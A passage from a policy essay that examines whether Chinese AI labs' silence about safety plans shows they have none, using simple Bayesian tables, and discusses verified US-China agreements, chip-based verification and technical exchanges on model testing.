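Silence raises the probability that a lab has no plan from 50% to 83%. But this assumes that only 20% of labs with plans stay silent, as in a country where labs usually publish their plans. If most labs with plans keep them private, silence raises the probability much less.

| Chance that a lab with a plan is silent | Probability that a silent lab has no plan |
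|---|---|
| 20% | 83% |
| 70% | 58% |
| 95% | 50% |

At 70%, silence barely changes the estimate, and at 95% it doesn't change it at all. American race arguments implicitly use a figure close to the 20% in the first row, which fits American developers. Chinese labs have less to gain from publishing, and Zhipu says it has an unpublished internal plan. That single unverified answer can't establish the right figure for China, but it suggests that 20% is too low.

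The result also depends on how confident the outsider was beforehand. Someone who was already 80% sure that a lab had no plan would be 84% sure after its silence, even with the 70% figure. That person would sound as confident as the one in the first row, but nearly all of the confidence would come from other evidence. Such evidence may well exist, including the Moonshot technicians' remark that safety research was "overrated".

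Counting the four labs' silence as four separate pieces of evidence would also be a mistake. If they are all quiet because of the same norms, each additional lab's silence adds little evidence.

The later steps add more uncertainty. Suppose a lab without a plan has a 70% chance of not caring about the danger, and a lab that doesn't care has a 70% chance of refusing to slow down under an agreement. The whole chain then holds only about 41% of the time if one starts from 83%, and about 28% if one starts from 58%. These figures don't estimate whether China would refuse, because Beijing could refuse for McGuire's reasons, whatever the labs think.

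### Why a lab without a plan might accept an agreement

In a verified agreement, each side can check that the other is keeping its promises, perhaps through inspections of data centres or chips that report how their owners use them. A control plan covers a lab's own models, while an agreement also limits its rivals, so a lab may want an agreement even if it has no control plan.

Liu's post illustrates the difference. He offers no plan for controlling AI, but the reason he gives for not slowing down is that everyone else would carry on. A verified agreement to slow down would remove that reason, though he might still object to one that left Anthropic in the lead.

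McGuire also thinks China's refusal could end. He thinks Beijing would probably see even modest limits on American AI as in its interest if the American lead were large and growing, and would then be far more likely to comply because it would fear detection and reprisal. On his account, China's willingness depends on its incentives, and it could agree without its labs becoming any more worried about superintelligence.

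Uren suggests another selfish motive. He expects Chinese regulators to eventually restrict the release of very capable open models, because criminals will use them for attacks that embarrass the Communist Party. He favours tighter chip controls but thinks Washington should talk to those regulators now, while it can still influence the rules.

Some Chinese experts are open to cooperation with the United States under certain conditions. According to AI Safety in China, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants the two countries to exchange incident reports and methods for evaluating models, but says China would not accept rules defined by the United States alone. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University calls a sweeping agreement unrealistic and favours narrow technical exchanges and exercises. Neither speaks for the government or for a lab.

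The hardest part of an agreement with China would be verifying it. McGuire says no such agreement could be verified, though he doesn't explain why. ChinAI warns that tighter chip controls would undermine cooperation, especially if chips prove useful for verification. Inspectors would probably find it easier to trust chips that both countries use than chips that China designed alone because it couldn't buy American ones.

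### Nothing for others to check

The race argument is right that silence causes problems. An American company deciding whether to delay a dangerous model would want to know what a Chinese competitor would do with a similar one. If the competitor had published a threshold, the American company could compare it with the competitor's test results and see whether the competitor kept its word. It can't do this if the competitor has published nothing, whether the reason is indifference, caution, or a good plan that nobody outside has read.

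Open weights solve part of the problem by letting outsiders test models without the developer's permission, as they have with DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. But a released model's weights don't show what the lab is doing with its unreleased models, or who could stop a training run that went wrong. American developers' published policies don't fully cover these points either, and several developers have weakened theirs.

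Sheehan would start with working-level talks about how each country tests its models. He acknowledges that learning to test for a dangerous capability can help a lab build it, but he thinks the two sides could safely share fairly general information. Such talks could improve the tests China runs for its own security without requiring a Chinese lab to publish anything. He thinks those tests matter to Americans however far ahead the United States is.
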